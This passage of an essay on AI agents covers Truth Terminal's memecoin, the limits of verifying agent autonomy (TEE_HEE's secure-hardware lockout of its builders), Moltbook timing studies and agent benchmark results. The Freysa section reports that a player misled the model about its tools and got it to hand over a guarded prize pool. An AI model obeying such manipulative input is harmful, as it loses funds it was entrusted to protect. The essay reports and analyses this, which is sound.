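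"Received" is a better word than "earned" for Truth Terminal's money because the bot, unlike a celebrity paid to promote a coin, could not refuse the deal or spend the proceeds without Ayrey. There is still a reasonable case for "earned". Walker notes that memecoin investors often send tokens to the public figure a coin is based on, hoping for promotion. If a celebrity accepted such tokens and praised the coin, most people would say the celebrity had earned the money by advertising, and Truth Terminal's posts also served as advertising. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, told Walker the project suggested that people would soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money".

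### Ayrey's own tokens

Strangers also sent GOAT to Ayrey. This created a conflict of interest, because he approved the bot's posts and owned the token they promoted.

In the week after the endorsement, he said he held some GOAT but had kept the amount "deliberately low" so that greed would not distort his incentives. On 21 October, ten days after the endorsement, he said he held 1.25 million tokens. According to ChainCatcher, he said the tokens were gifts, that he had given some to friends and AI researchers, and that he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked for trading to be fair. He also promised not to touch the bot's holdings until he had set up a transparent way of governing them.

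The disclosure is consistent with outside evidence. His tokens and the bot's add up to 0.32% of the supply, and Blockworks had estimated about 0.3% from public blockchain data. His own holding was "low" as a share of all GOAT, at 0.125%, but at 30 cents a token it was worth $375,000, over seven times Andreessen's gift. At the peak it was worth $1.7 million.

Ayrey's promise not to sell his own GOAT removed the most obvious temptation, but he still benefited, at least on paper, whenever the price rose. In January 2025, he sold some of the bot's Fartcoin and used the proceeds to buy it more GOAT. GOAT rose 16%, according to CoinGape, as did the value of his own tokens. He said at the time that he intended to give his GOAT away when circumstances allowed, but he didn't name a date. He may have made the purchase for the bot's benefit, but an independent trustee could have done the same without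 a conflict of interest.

This caused lasting suspicion. On 29 October 2024, someone took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a different memecoin. Some people wondered whether he had staged the hack to make money. An independent blockchain investigator published a report that supported his version of events and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation.

### Persuasion or speculation?

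Andreessen attributed GOAT's rise to the bot's marketing. If he was right, a language model persuaded people to value a worthless token at $300 million, which would be impressive and rather alarming. The alternative is that traders were looking for a story to bet on, and Truth Terminal happened to be a good one.

The early prices give the persuasion theory some support. GOAT rose from $1.8 million to $19 million soon after the endorsement, and few memecoins come close to that. *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) reports that only 0.198% of launches "graduated" within 24 hours, meaning they sold enough to move from pump.fun to an open exchange. Those launches took place in a different market than in October 2024, so the figure is only a rough guide.

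GOAT's largest jump in dollar terms that week came mostly from a post written by a human, not by the bot. On 15 October, the viral post about Andreessen's gift credited the agent with having "spawned" a $150 million cryptocurrency. DL News reports that GOAT doubled by the end of the day as X users, apparently misreading the post, repeated that the bot had created the coin itself. Much of the post's appeal came from this error.

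Traders had also paid high prices for tokens with similar stories but no persuasive bot. In 2023, an Australian artist designed a memecoin called Turbo, mostly with GPT-4, and it reached $77 million within weeks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin*). When GOAT appeared, Turbo was worth $481 million. A token based on Moo Deng, a baby hippopotamus in a Thai zoo, was worth $90 million. SCOOP became worth millions because of a passage in an old chat log.

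Tokens attached to Truth Terminal's imitators provide a better test of why GOAT rose. If it rose because Truth Terminal was unusually persuasive, they should have done much worse, or at least have risen and fallen at different times, depending on what each agent wrote. The tokens should have moved together if traders were betting on a fashion for AI agents.

Tokens attached to AI agents mostly rose and fell together. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied a group of them, including GOAT and several that followed it. Most peaked between late 2024 and early 2025, and they then fell by 88% to 99%, with an average of 93%. SOL fell 54% from its high to its low over the study period, so a general decline in cryptocurrency explains only part of this. One of GOAT's imitators was Zerebro, whose paper, *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), cites GOAT as proof that AI-generated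 stories can move markets. The biggest imitator was ai16z, a play on a16z, the name of Andreessen's firm. It offered an AI-run investment fund rather than an obscene religion like GOAT's, and its market value peaked at $2.7 billion in January 2025, about twice GOAT's record. Another agent's token, Axelrod, reached $22.7 million, although the agent never managed more than $2,244.

The crash is weak evidence for speculation, since most memecoins crash. The shared timing is stronger evidence, as is the fact that a very different agent did better than Truth Terminal. But the study concentrates on agents that attracted money. One platform had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, and most never became widely known, so an AI theme was not enough by itself. Truth Terminal's writing probably helps explain why traders chose GOAT over thousands of other coins, and their appetite for such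 stories explains how high its price went.

GOAT's buyers did slightly better than the imitators' buyers. Of the nearly 288,000 wallets that Yu and colleagues examined, 36% were in profit by the end of February 2026, the highest share for any of the eleven projects, and 54% had lost money. The median result was a loss of one cent. The top 1% of the winners took 78% of the gains. These figures are approximate, because the researchers inferred trades from daily balances and may have counted some gifts as purchases.

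Truth Terminal's following grew from 113,000 in October 2024 to nearly 250,000 a year later, when the bot was still posting dozens of times on many days. Over that year, GOAT's market value fell from several hundred million dollars to about $80 million. If the bot's posts had kept the price up, a following twice the size should have slowed the fall.

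## How can an outsider tell what an agent did by itself?

A post from an AI account looks the same whether the model wrote and published it unaided, a person picked it from twenty drafts, or a person typed it. Payments are also ambiguous, because a blockchain records which key signed a payment but not who decided to make it.

Readers who see only the best of a model's drafts will think the model far more gifted than it is. If a model writes something striking one time in twenty, a batch of twenty drafts will contain at least one striking post 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20).

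### Five questions

"Autonomous" can mean several different things, and an agent may have some of them without the others. Five questions separate them:

| | AutoGPT | ChaosGPT | Truth Terminal | TEE_HEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The user | Its anonymous maker | Ayrey, mainly through the training data | Its builders, in the program |
| Who selected the outputs? | The user, command by command; in continuous mode, nobody | Nobody during the run | Ayrey | Nobody |
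| Who held the passwords and keys? | The user | The maker | Ayrey | The program, though it kept the X password for only seven days |
| Who repaired failures? | Sometimes the model, otherwise the user | The model or the maker | Ayrey | Nobody could without shutting it down |
| Who could stop it? | The user or OpenAI | The maker, OpenAI or Twitter | Ayrey or X | Its builders, X or the model's provider |

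People set the goals of all four agents and could stop all four. The agents differ most in who selected their outputs and who held their passwords.

The passwords matter most to an outsider, because anyone who has them can post without running the model. Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own tweets, and he was probably telling the truth, but he could not prove it. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free*, written by the builders of TEE_HEE, uses Truth Terminal as its example of this difficulty and points out that a promise to forget a password is worthless as evidence, since people cannot forget things on purpose.

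### How TEE_HEE locked out its builders

TEE_HEE went live on X on 29 October 2024, during the excitement over Truth Terminal's memecoin. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, built it with people from the cryptocurrency projects Teleport and Flashbots. They ran the scaffold in a trusted execution environment, which is secure hardware that runs a program in a way its owner cannot secretly read or alter. The handover went as follows:

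1. The builders started the program and gave it the password to an email account.
2. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated inside the secure hardware.
3. Using an automated browser, it logged in to the X account and changed that password too. It linked the account to the locked email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
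4. It obtained a token for posting through X's API, and from then on it posted every thirty minutes.

The wallet was simpler. The program generated the private key to an Ethereum address inside the hardware and never sent it out.

To give outsiders evidence that all this happened, the hardware produces a signed certificate called a remote attestation. The certificate contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole software image, which would change if anyone altered a single character of the code. It also contains the name of the X account and a signature traceable to Intel, which made the chip. The program requested the certificate immediately after resetting the password. A sceptic can read the published code, build it, compute its hash and compare that with the hash in the certificate.

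Few people would go to that trouble, and the announcement did not make it easy. It had the word "TODO" in place of links to the certificate, the program image and the virtual machine image, although it did link to the code and to a measurement at the end.

If the hashes match, the certificate proves that this program, and no human, had control of the account and the wallet. Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT had left people wondering about Ayrey's motives. Phala, a company whose software TEE_HEE ran on, reported that a stranger created a memecoin named $TEE about ninety minutes after TEE_HEE's launch. TEE_HEE's builders could not have added an endorsement of the coin to its feed that week unless they had written it into the code beforehand.

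But the certificate applies to the program, not the language model inside it. A program with no language model that posted one line every half hour from a human-written list could get an equally valid certificate, and only someone who read the code would know the difference. TEE_HEE's builders also wrote its program and set its schedule, so their earlier choices still shaped what the agent did, even though it was protected from their later interference.

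The model ran elsewhere. The scaffold sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and the builders acknowledged that they trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully. A dishonest provider could have returned text typed by a person, and the certificate would have looked the same.

The lock on the X account was also temporary. After seven days the program was to print the account's credentials to a log, so the builders could recover the account or pass it to another AI. At one post every half hour, the guarantee would cover about 336 posts. Later posts would be as hard to verify as Truth Terminal's. The builders could also unplug the machine at any time.

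None of this shows whether an agent is competent. TEE_HEE's job was to post, and its certificate would have been just as valid if the posts had been nonsense.

An AI can act by itself without such a certificate, so Nous Research went too far in concluding that an AI without one is "just a sophisticated puppet". AutoGPT in continuous mode had no certificate, yet it chose its own commands with nobody approving them, although its owner had no way to prove this to others.

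### Eliza and Freysa

After Truth Terminal, many people who wanted a crypto agent used Eliza, an open-source scaffold that became the common toolkit for such agents. Most did not train a model or rent secure hardware. The paper *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) explains that the builder writes a character file containing the agent's backstory, traits and style of speech, along with the model it should call and the services it should connect to. An Eliza user could change an agent's personality by editing text, whereas Ayrey had needed a large training set to give his bot one.

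A builder can add or leave out the other parts of the scaffold. "Providers" put current information into the prompt, such as the time, market prices or the contents of a wallet. "Actions" are the things the agent can do, including placing buy and sell orders. "Evaluators" extract facts from a conversation and save them to memory. One built-in provider calculates a boredom level for the agent from recent messages. If the agent seems to lose interest in a conversation, a follower might attribute the boredom to the model, even though ordinary code computed it.

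Gao and colleagues emphasised that every part of Eliza is "under the full control of its user". The toolkit supports human approval and has a plugin for trusted execution environments, but an agent can run without either. An outsider therefore can't answer any of the five questions just by knowing that an agent runs on Eliza. Two Eliza agents with similar feeds could be getting very different amounts of human help.

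Freysa, an agent from the same period, had real authority over money. In a game that opened on 22 November 2024, players paid in Ethereum's currency to message a language model guarding a prize pool. The model had a tool for transferring the whole pool to the sender, which would end the game. The price of a message rose to $444.36 during the game. According to Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, 195 people had sent 482 messages by the time one of them won about $45,000. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), gives a slightly higher value.

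The winner's message misled the model about what its tools were for. The OECD entry treats the payment as an unauthorised transfer and a harm to property, which is a little odd, since the players had paid for a chance to cause that transfer. Still, the safeguard clearly failed. It worked for 481 messages but not for the next, and that one failure was enough to lose all the money.

Freysa is also a difficult case for anyone who defines autonomy as acting without an owner's intervention, because it did what a stranger wanted. Its prompt and source code were public, so players could see what its makers had told it to do. No person approved the payment. By the table's standards, Freysa acted more independently than Truth Terminal ever did in public.

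### Moltbook

The largest attempt to separate agents' behaviour from their owners' concerned Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in late January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days, agents on the site debated their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. Screenshots of these posts spread widely.

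Wiz, a security company, soon found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agents (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*). Moltbook did not check whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script. Its database was also open to the public, so an outsider could edit live posts or pose as any agent. According to Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, nobody could verify whether an agent or an impostor had made a given post (Fortune, 2026). Moltbook fixed the vulnerability after Wiz pointed it out.

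The figure of 1.5 million is a poor measure of the conversation on the site. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the site's posts on 2 February and found that only 20,894 agents had ever posted, about 1.3% of those registered.

### Judging by the clock

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, which Li calls its heartbeat, to check Moltbook, where it may post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time. To measure how irregular each agent's posting was, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average.

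Two hypothetical agents each make six posts over twenty hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, for a score of about 0.16. The second leaves gaps of 6, 12, 12 and 30 minutes and then 19 hours, for a score of about 1.9. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. The method needs at least five posts per agent, so it could classify only 9,838 agents, leaving out the other 82%. It classified 15.3% of the 9,838 as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as in between.

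Li then traced six themes that had made headlines to the first agent to post about each. None began with a clearly regular agent, and Li concluded that the famous posts were overwhelmingly the work of humans. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of those agents. If 15.3% of agents are regular, four picked at random would include no regular one about 51% of the time (0.847^4).

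Li also argued that themes which faded after an outage in early February must have depended on human effort. Anti-human posts fell the most, from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. But talk of "my human", which Li attributed to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions to agents, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than talk of Crustafarianism or consciousness. A decline is therefore a poor guide to who was behind a theme, especially as internet fads tend to decline anyway.

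The outage was also supposed to validate the timing method. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That makes sense if attentive owners reconnected first. But Li elsewhere explains a surge of regular agents after the restart by saying that they "required no manual reconfiguration", which contradicts the claim that every agent had to be reconnected by hand.

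The dates of the outage are also a problem. Li's start and end times are about 68 hours apart, not the 44 hours Li reports, and *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a Moltbook post from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline. Li had no posts of known origin, so without the outage as a check there is little evidence that the scores measure human involvement.

Luo and colleagues ran two timing tests on the same 10,659 agents. One checked for signs of a human day, such as few posts overnight and silences of more than twelve hours, and flagged 8.8% of the agents as possibly human-controlled. The other used Li's cut-off of 1 and flagged 20.1%. Both percentages are too low because the tests need at least three posts per agent, and only about 4,200 agents had that many. Among those, the tests flagged roughly 22% and 51%. The second figure is close to Li's, so Li's measure gives stable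 results, but an equally reasonable measure flags fewer than half as many agents.

The first test converts all times to US Eastern Time, so an owner in Singapore who posts by hand during the day would appear to post through the night, as a machine could.

Lewis accepted that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but objected to treating irregular posting as evidence of human involvement. An agent can post at irregular times because another agent mentioned it, a request failed and the scaffold retried it, or its owner closed the laptop.

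Lewis looked instead for posting at a rate no human could sustain. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. It once published two comments of more than 700 characters each within a thousandth of a second of each other, so nobody typed them into the site one after the other. Even so, Moltbook briefly suspended the agent for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI.

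Such speeds rule out a person typing the comments, but they don't rule out human puppeteering, as Lewis thought they did. Four accounts in Li's data are a good counterexample. They produced 32% of the comments Li first collected, nearly all of them on 5 February, and when they commented on the same post, they typically did so twelve seconds apart. Li inferred that one person was running all four by script, although the comments were more varied than usual, which is some evidence against a single operator. Either way, the posting was automatic, and a person almost certainly came up with the campaign.

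### What the owners put in

An owner can also influence an agent without touching its posts. OpenClaw agents read a file describing their personality each time they wake, and the owner can write anything in it. If the owner uses the file to instruct an agent to preach a religion, the agent will do so at regular intervals, so Li's method would class it as autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to a "programmable persona" than to independent actors, though it notes that some owners leave them a good deal of freedom.

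Luo and colleagues found traces of this influence by comparing agents' posts with their owners' tweets. They measured 43 features of the writing, from the share of capital letters to talk of cryptocurrency, and 37 were correlated between owner and agent. Nearly all of these correlations remained when the researchers removed the agents that looked human-controlled. Agents with no public description also resembled their owners, which suggests that agents had picked up some of the resemblance from everyday work on their owners' files and messages.

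The correlations were small. The largest was 0.17, which means an owner's habits accounted for about 3% of the variation in even the best-matched feature. Most of the differences between agents' writing came from other sources, such as the choice of model, the posts an agent had just read, or chance.

For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) asked the owners directly. They interviewed 11 and surveyed 53 others, mostly people whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. Of the 53 surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup at some point, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. Just over half had supplied material of their own.

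The interviews show how far an owner can steer an agent without writing its posts. One man noticed that his agent kept replying to the same sort of thing and widened its brief from food affordability to finance. Another, who had fed his agent theology, sects, slug biology and a religion he had made up, was surprised when it developed themes he had "never explicitly told it". He and the model both contributed to the result, and timestamps can't show how much came from each.

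These owners volunteered, and they had reasons to present their agents as independent. Several were running experiments on agent independence. They said they gave their agents direction and material but did not dictate posts. Lai and colleagues could not check this, because Moltbook keeps no record of whether an owner drafted or edited an agent's posts.

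## Was the weak part the scaffold or the model?

Both were weak in 2023, but the model was the bigger problem. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in AutoGPT's scaffold let the agent complete more than six times as many simulated household tasks. On a different test, GPT-4 with better tools scored 15%, about three times as high as AutoGPT running on GPT-4, but people scored 92%.

### One scaffold, several models

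Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT-style agents on two sets of tasks in mid-2023. The shopping tasks used WebShop, an imitation online shop with about 1.18 million real Amazon products. A typical request was for a folding storage box in faux leather, easy to install and 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres. The agent could search, open items, go back and buy. It succeeded only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all matched the request. The household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop, came from ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent moves through with text commands.

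The scaffold was the same for every model. The request became AutoGPT's goal, and each possible action became one of its commands.

| Model | Shopping (50 tasks) | Household (134 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Program trained for the task, without AutoGPT | 22.7% | 30.6% |

The programs in the last row had learned these particular tasks by imitating demonstrations. They were also allowed more steps, 100 in the shop against AutoGPT's 20 and 50 in the house against 35.

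The agent completed 65 household tasks with GPT-4 and only 10 with GPT-3.5, so luck can't explain the difference. The shopping result is less certain, because 24% and 12% of 50 tasks are only 12 and 6. A program that always bought the first search result got 6%. GPT-4's lead over the trained program in the shop was less than one task, so Yang and colleagues had little basis for calling GPT-4 superior.

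Yang and colleagues thought the weaker models failed at the household tasks because the instructions don't spell out every step. An agent told to heat a mug must work out how to do it, and GPT-3.5 and Claude struggled with that. They also suspected that adding complete worked examples to the prompt, a change to the scaffold, would have helped.

GPT-4 also bought the wrong item less often, though most of its purchases were still wrong. It made a purchase in 68% of its attempts, and 35% of those purchases were right, compared with 86% and 14% for GPT-3.5. When an agent is spending real money, buying nothing is better than buying the wrong item.

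Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, scored zero because it could not write its replies in the required format. The scaffold never received a command it could carry out, so the score doesn't measure how well Vicuna could shop. A scaffold that accepted loosely formatted replies might have got some usable commands from it.

### Advice from a trained program

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues changed the scaffold. Before each decision, it put the trained program's suggested actions into the prompt, with a note asking the model to treat them as a reference and use its own judgement. In the shop, this helped about as much as a better model did:

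| Scaffold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT alone | 12% | 24% |
| AutoGPT with five suggestions per step | 23% | 32% |

Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added 12 percentage points without suggestions and 9 with them. Adding suggestions raised GPT-3.5's score by 11 points and GPT-4's by 8. From these figures alone, it is hard to tell whether the scaffold or the model held the agent back.

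But GPT-3.5 with suggestions only matched the trained program's own score, so it may have contributed very little. With random suggestions instead, its score fell to 6%. GPT-4 rejected more of the advice than the other models did, and scored higher than either it or the trained program had alone.

The results on household tasks fit this reading. With one suggestion per step, GPT-4's score rose slightly, from 48.5% to 51.5%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 7.5% to 3%. Advice seems to have been most useful to a model that could tell when the advice was bad. It also required a program trained on the task, but people wanted AutoGPT for tasks that nobody had trained a program to do.

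### One model, several scaffolds

GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, allows the opposite comparison. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wanted questions that people would find simple but tedious, each with one short answer that a program could check. One question is how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

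Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools.

| Method | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
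| GPT-4 with plugins picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

AutoGPT correctly answered 21 of the Level 1 questions and one of the Level 2 questions. GPT-4 without tools averaged about 13 at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2. Adding the scaffold, with its web searches and files, therefore raised the total from about 20 correct answers to 22. AutoGPT also took about as long as a person, whereas GPT-4 alone replied in seconds.

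GPT-4 could answer some questions without the web because it had memorised the relevant facts. More oddly, it did worse at Level 2 when AutoGPT gave it web access. Mialon and colleagues suspected the prompt and settings that AutoGPT used to call GPT-4, and thought the agent should be re-evaluated. The repetition and lost results that testers had run into that spring would also have hurt AutoGPT more on longer questions.

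Craig Swift, one of GAIA's makers, worked at AutoGPT, so the researchers are less likely to have set the program up badly or wanted it to fail.

The plugin results are the best evidence that AutoGPT's scaffold wasted some of GPT-4's ability. ChatGPT offered plugins for browsing, reading files and calculating. For each question, a person chose either up to three plugins or a mode that could run code. GPT-4 then worked on the question, sometimes refining a search or backtracking when a result was poor. It answered about 68 of the 466 questions this way, compared with 22 for AutoGPT.

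Some of the credit for GPT-4's plugin score belongs to the person who chose the plugins, since AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues called the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do if its tools were always chosen well for it. Even with that help, GPT-4 failed every Level 3 question.

### GAIA after 2023

By January 2025, the best system in a table by Gao and colleagues averaged 49% on GAIA. The system, Langfun, got a quarter of the Level 3 questions right. The table also includes Eliza, the toolkit behind many of the crypto agents that followed Truth Terminal:

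| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 15% | 0.6% | 0% | 5% |
| Eliza | 32% | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 27% | 15% | 29% |
| Langfun | 58% | 52% | 25% | 49% |

Eliza scored 19% on GAIA using three agents that voted on each answer. Gao and colleagues don't name the model the agents used, so we can't tell from the score how much was due to the scaffold and how much to the model. If they used GPT-4o or an equally strong model, the scaffold did worse than the GPT-4o system in the table. GAIA is also a slightly unfair test of Eliza, which is a toolkit for posting on social media and trading tokens.

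The table seems to mix question sets as well. AutoGPT's exact score on Level 2 was 0.63%, or one of 159 questions. A system called GPTSwarm got 20.93%, or 18 of 86. GAIA has 245 Level 2 questions, which is the sum of 159 and 86, so the two systems probably answered different ones. Differences of a few points between rows therefore mean little, but the gap between 5% and 49% is too large to come from the choice of questions.

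The rise from 5% to 49% also doesn't show how much the models contributed, because developers changed both the models and the scaffolds. Some later scores on public benchmarks may also be too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) found eight cases in which an agent working on a different set of web questions came across that benchmark's answers online. Of GAIA's 466 answers, 166 were public from the start and 300 were withheld.

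### Scaffolds still mattered in 2025

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine newer models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. Among other things, they compared specialised scaffolds with a general one of their own.

The general scaffold descended fairly directly from AutoGPT. It ran a loop of up to 200 steps and made a new plan every four. Its tools could search Google, open web pages, edit files, and run Python and other commands. With the same models, a specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing bugs in real software. So the scaffold still mattered, even with a stronger model. But the general scaffold was usually cheaper, and a hobbyist who wants one agent for everything might reasonably accept a lower score.

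No single scaffold was best, either. On tasks that used websites, Anthropic's models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's with SeeAct. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with one pairing of model and scaffold and $1,577 with another, although their scores were only two percentage points apart. A test that holds the scaffold fixed can therefore favour whichever model suits it, and this applies to Yang and colleagues' results too.

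Some failures had little to do with the model. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

The newer models still made mistakes with their tools. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run had at least one failed command, even when the agent eventually succeeded. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Errors may also be easier to correct on easier tasks, so correction may not explain all of the difference. But GPT-4 often didn't recover from failed commands, even though AutoGPT's scaffold had also given it the chance to.

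### Limits of the model that looked like faults of the scaffold

Much of AutoGPT's machinery existed to work around GPT-4's small context window. At 800 tokens per turn, as in the headphones example, fifty turns add 40,000 tokens, about five times what the window held.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a context window of 400,000 tokens. All fifty turns would take up a tenth of it, so the same simple scaffold could send the whole history every time and lose far less information, without a better design. A model can still make mistakes when the history is long, even though the information is there.

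Prices fell too. Kapoor and colleagues list GPT-5 at $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned in September 2025. At launch, GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60. Xiao's fifty-step task, with its 320,000 tokens of prompts and 80,000 of replies, would cost:

| Model | Prompts | Replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $9.60 | $4.80 | $14.40 |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
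| Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2025 | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.06 |

A hobbyist could now make twelve attempts with a much better model for what one attempt cost in 2023, or spend the money on extra steps in which the agent checks its work. The real saving may be smaller, because newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, and users pay for those tokens too.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

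A shopping score from 2023 and a coding score from 2026 have no common scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as one. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, records how long they take, and then runs each agent on the same tasks six times.

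METR then fits a curve to the results. It can be written as:

```
p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, an agent has about a 9% chance on a task ten times as long as its horizon.

| Model | Time horizon | Measurement published |
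|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Counting back 29 months from GPT-5, at one doubling every six or seven months, gives GPT-4 a horizon of roughly five to eight minutes. If *b* is 1, an agent with a six-minute horizon would complete about 9% of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a twelve-hour horizon about 92%.

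The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. AutoGPT could run all night with a horizon of a few minutes. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the figures would not apply to booking a restaurant or running a business.

The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so running it again would help only with the rest. The earlier arithmetic on fifty-step tasks may therefore be misleading, because it assumed that failures are random.

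The early progress was probably easier than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If GPT-4's horizon was around six minutes, a fairly small improvement would have raised it to half an hour.

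The recent figures are uncertain for a different reason: METR has few very long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any individual estimate.

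*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of tests in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. An agent that can do programming work that would take an expert a day might still do badly at finding a good business idea, which was close to the original pitch for AutoGPT.

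METR picks a scaffold for each model after some trial runs. The options include ReAct, the loop of thoughts and actions that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, and commercial coding agents such as Claude Code. If a loop from 2022 is still worth considering for a 2026 model, the basic design of the early agents was probably sound.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the natural comparison for AutoGPT, because it was also one programmer's project that anyone could copy. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) calls it a "DIY AI agent" and argues that it is less new than it feels. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it in November 2025. Willison (2026) counted 10,000 changes to the code by 600 contributors within three months, and 196,000 GitHub stars. AutoGPT had fewer stars after more than three years.

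The user installs OpenClaw on their own computer and writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Its scaffold runs much the same loop as AutoGPT, usually with a model the user rents from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenClaw is "always on" and can manage email and control a web browser.

Most of its reported uses are modest. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the craze, lists managing calendars, summarising emails and sending reminders. Freelancers and small businesses have used it to research possible customers, check their websites and update sales records. People were already using BabyAGI to look for customers in 2023, but it could not have read their email or updated their records. The agent that telephoned a restaurant did something more impressive, but that is a single story its user chose to tell.

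Like the reports from AutoGPT's first weeks, these come from people who were pleased with the results, and they don't include a success rate. Fortune cites experts who still thought such agents made too many errors. Most of AutoGPT's testers tried a few tasks and stopped, whereas people now give OpenClaw routine access to their accounts and keep it running.

OpenClaw has a better scaffold than AutoGPT as well as a better model, so the model doesn't explain the whole difference between them. AutoGPT had no standard command for sending email and no good way to reuse a procedure that had worked. OpenClaw has "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular jobs, and the agent can read the right one when a job comes up again.

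Still, a skill is only text, so it works only if the model can follow it. Like AutoGPT's scaffold, this one doesn't check whether the model has understood the instructions. Steinberger could give his agent a mailbox and a browser and expect useful results because he could rent a model that usually made sensible choices with them. Richards could have added an email command in 2023, but GPT-4 would probably have sent some emails it shouldn't have.

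### The factoring records of September 2026

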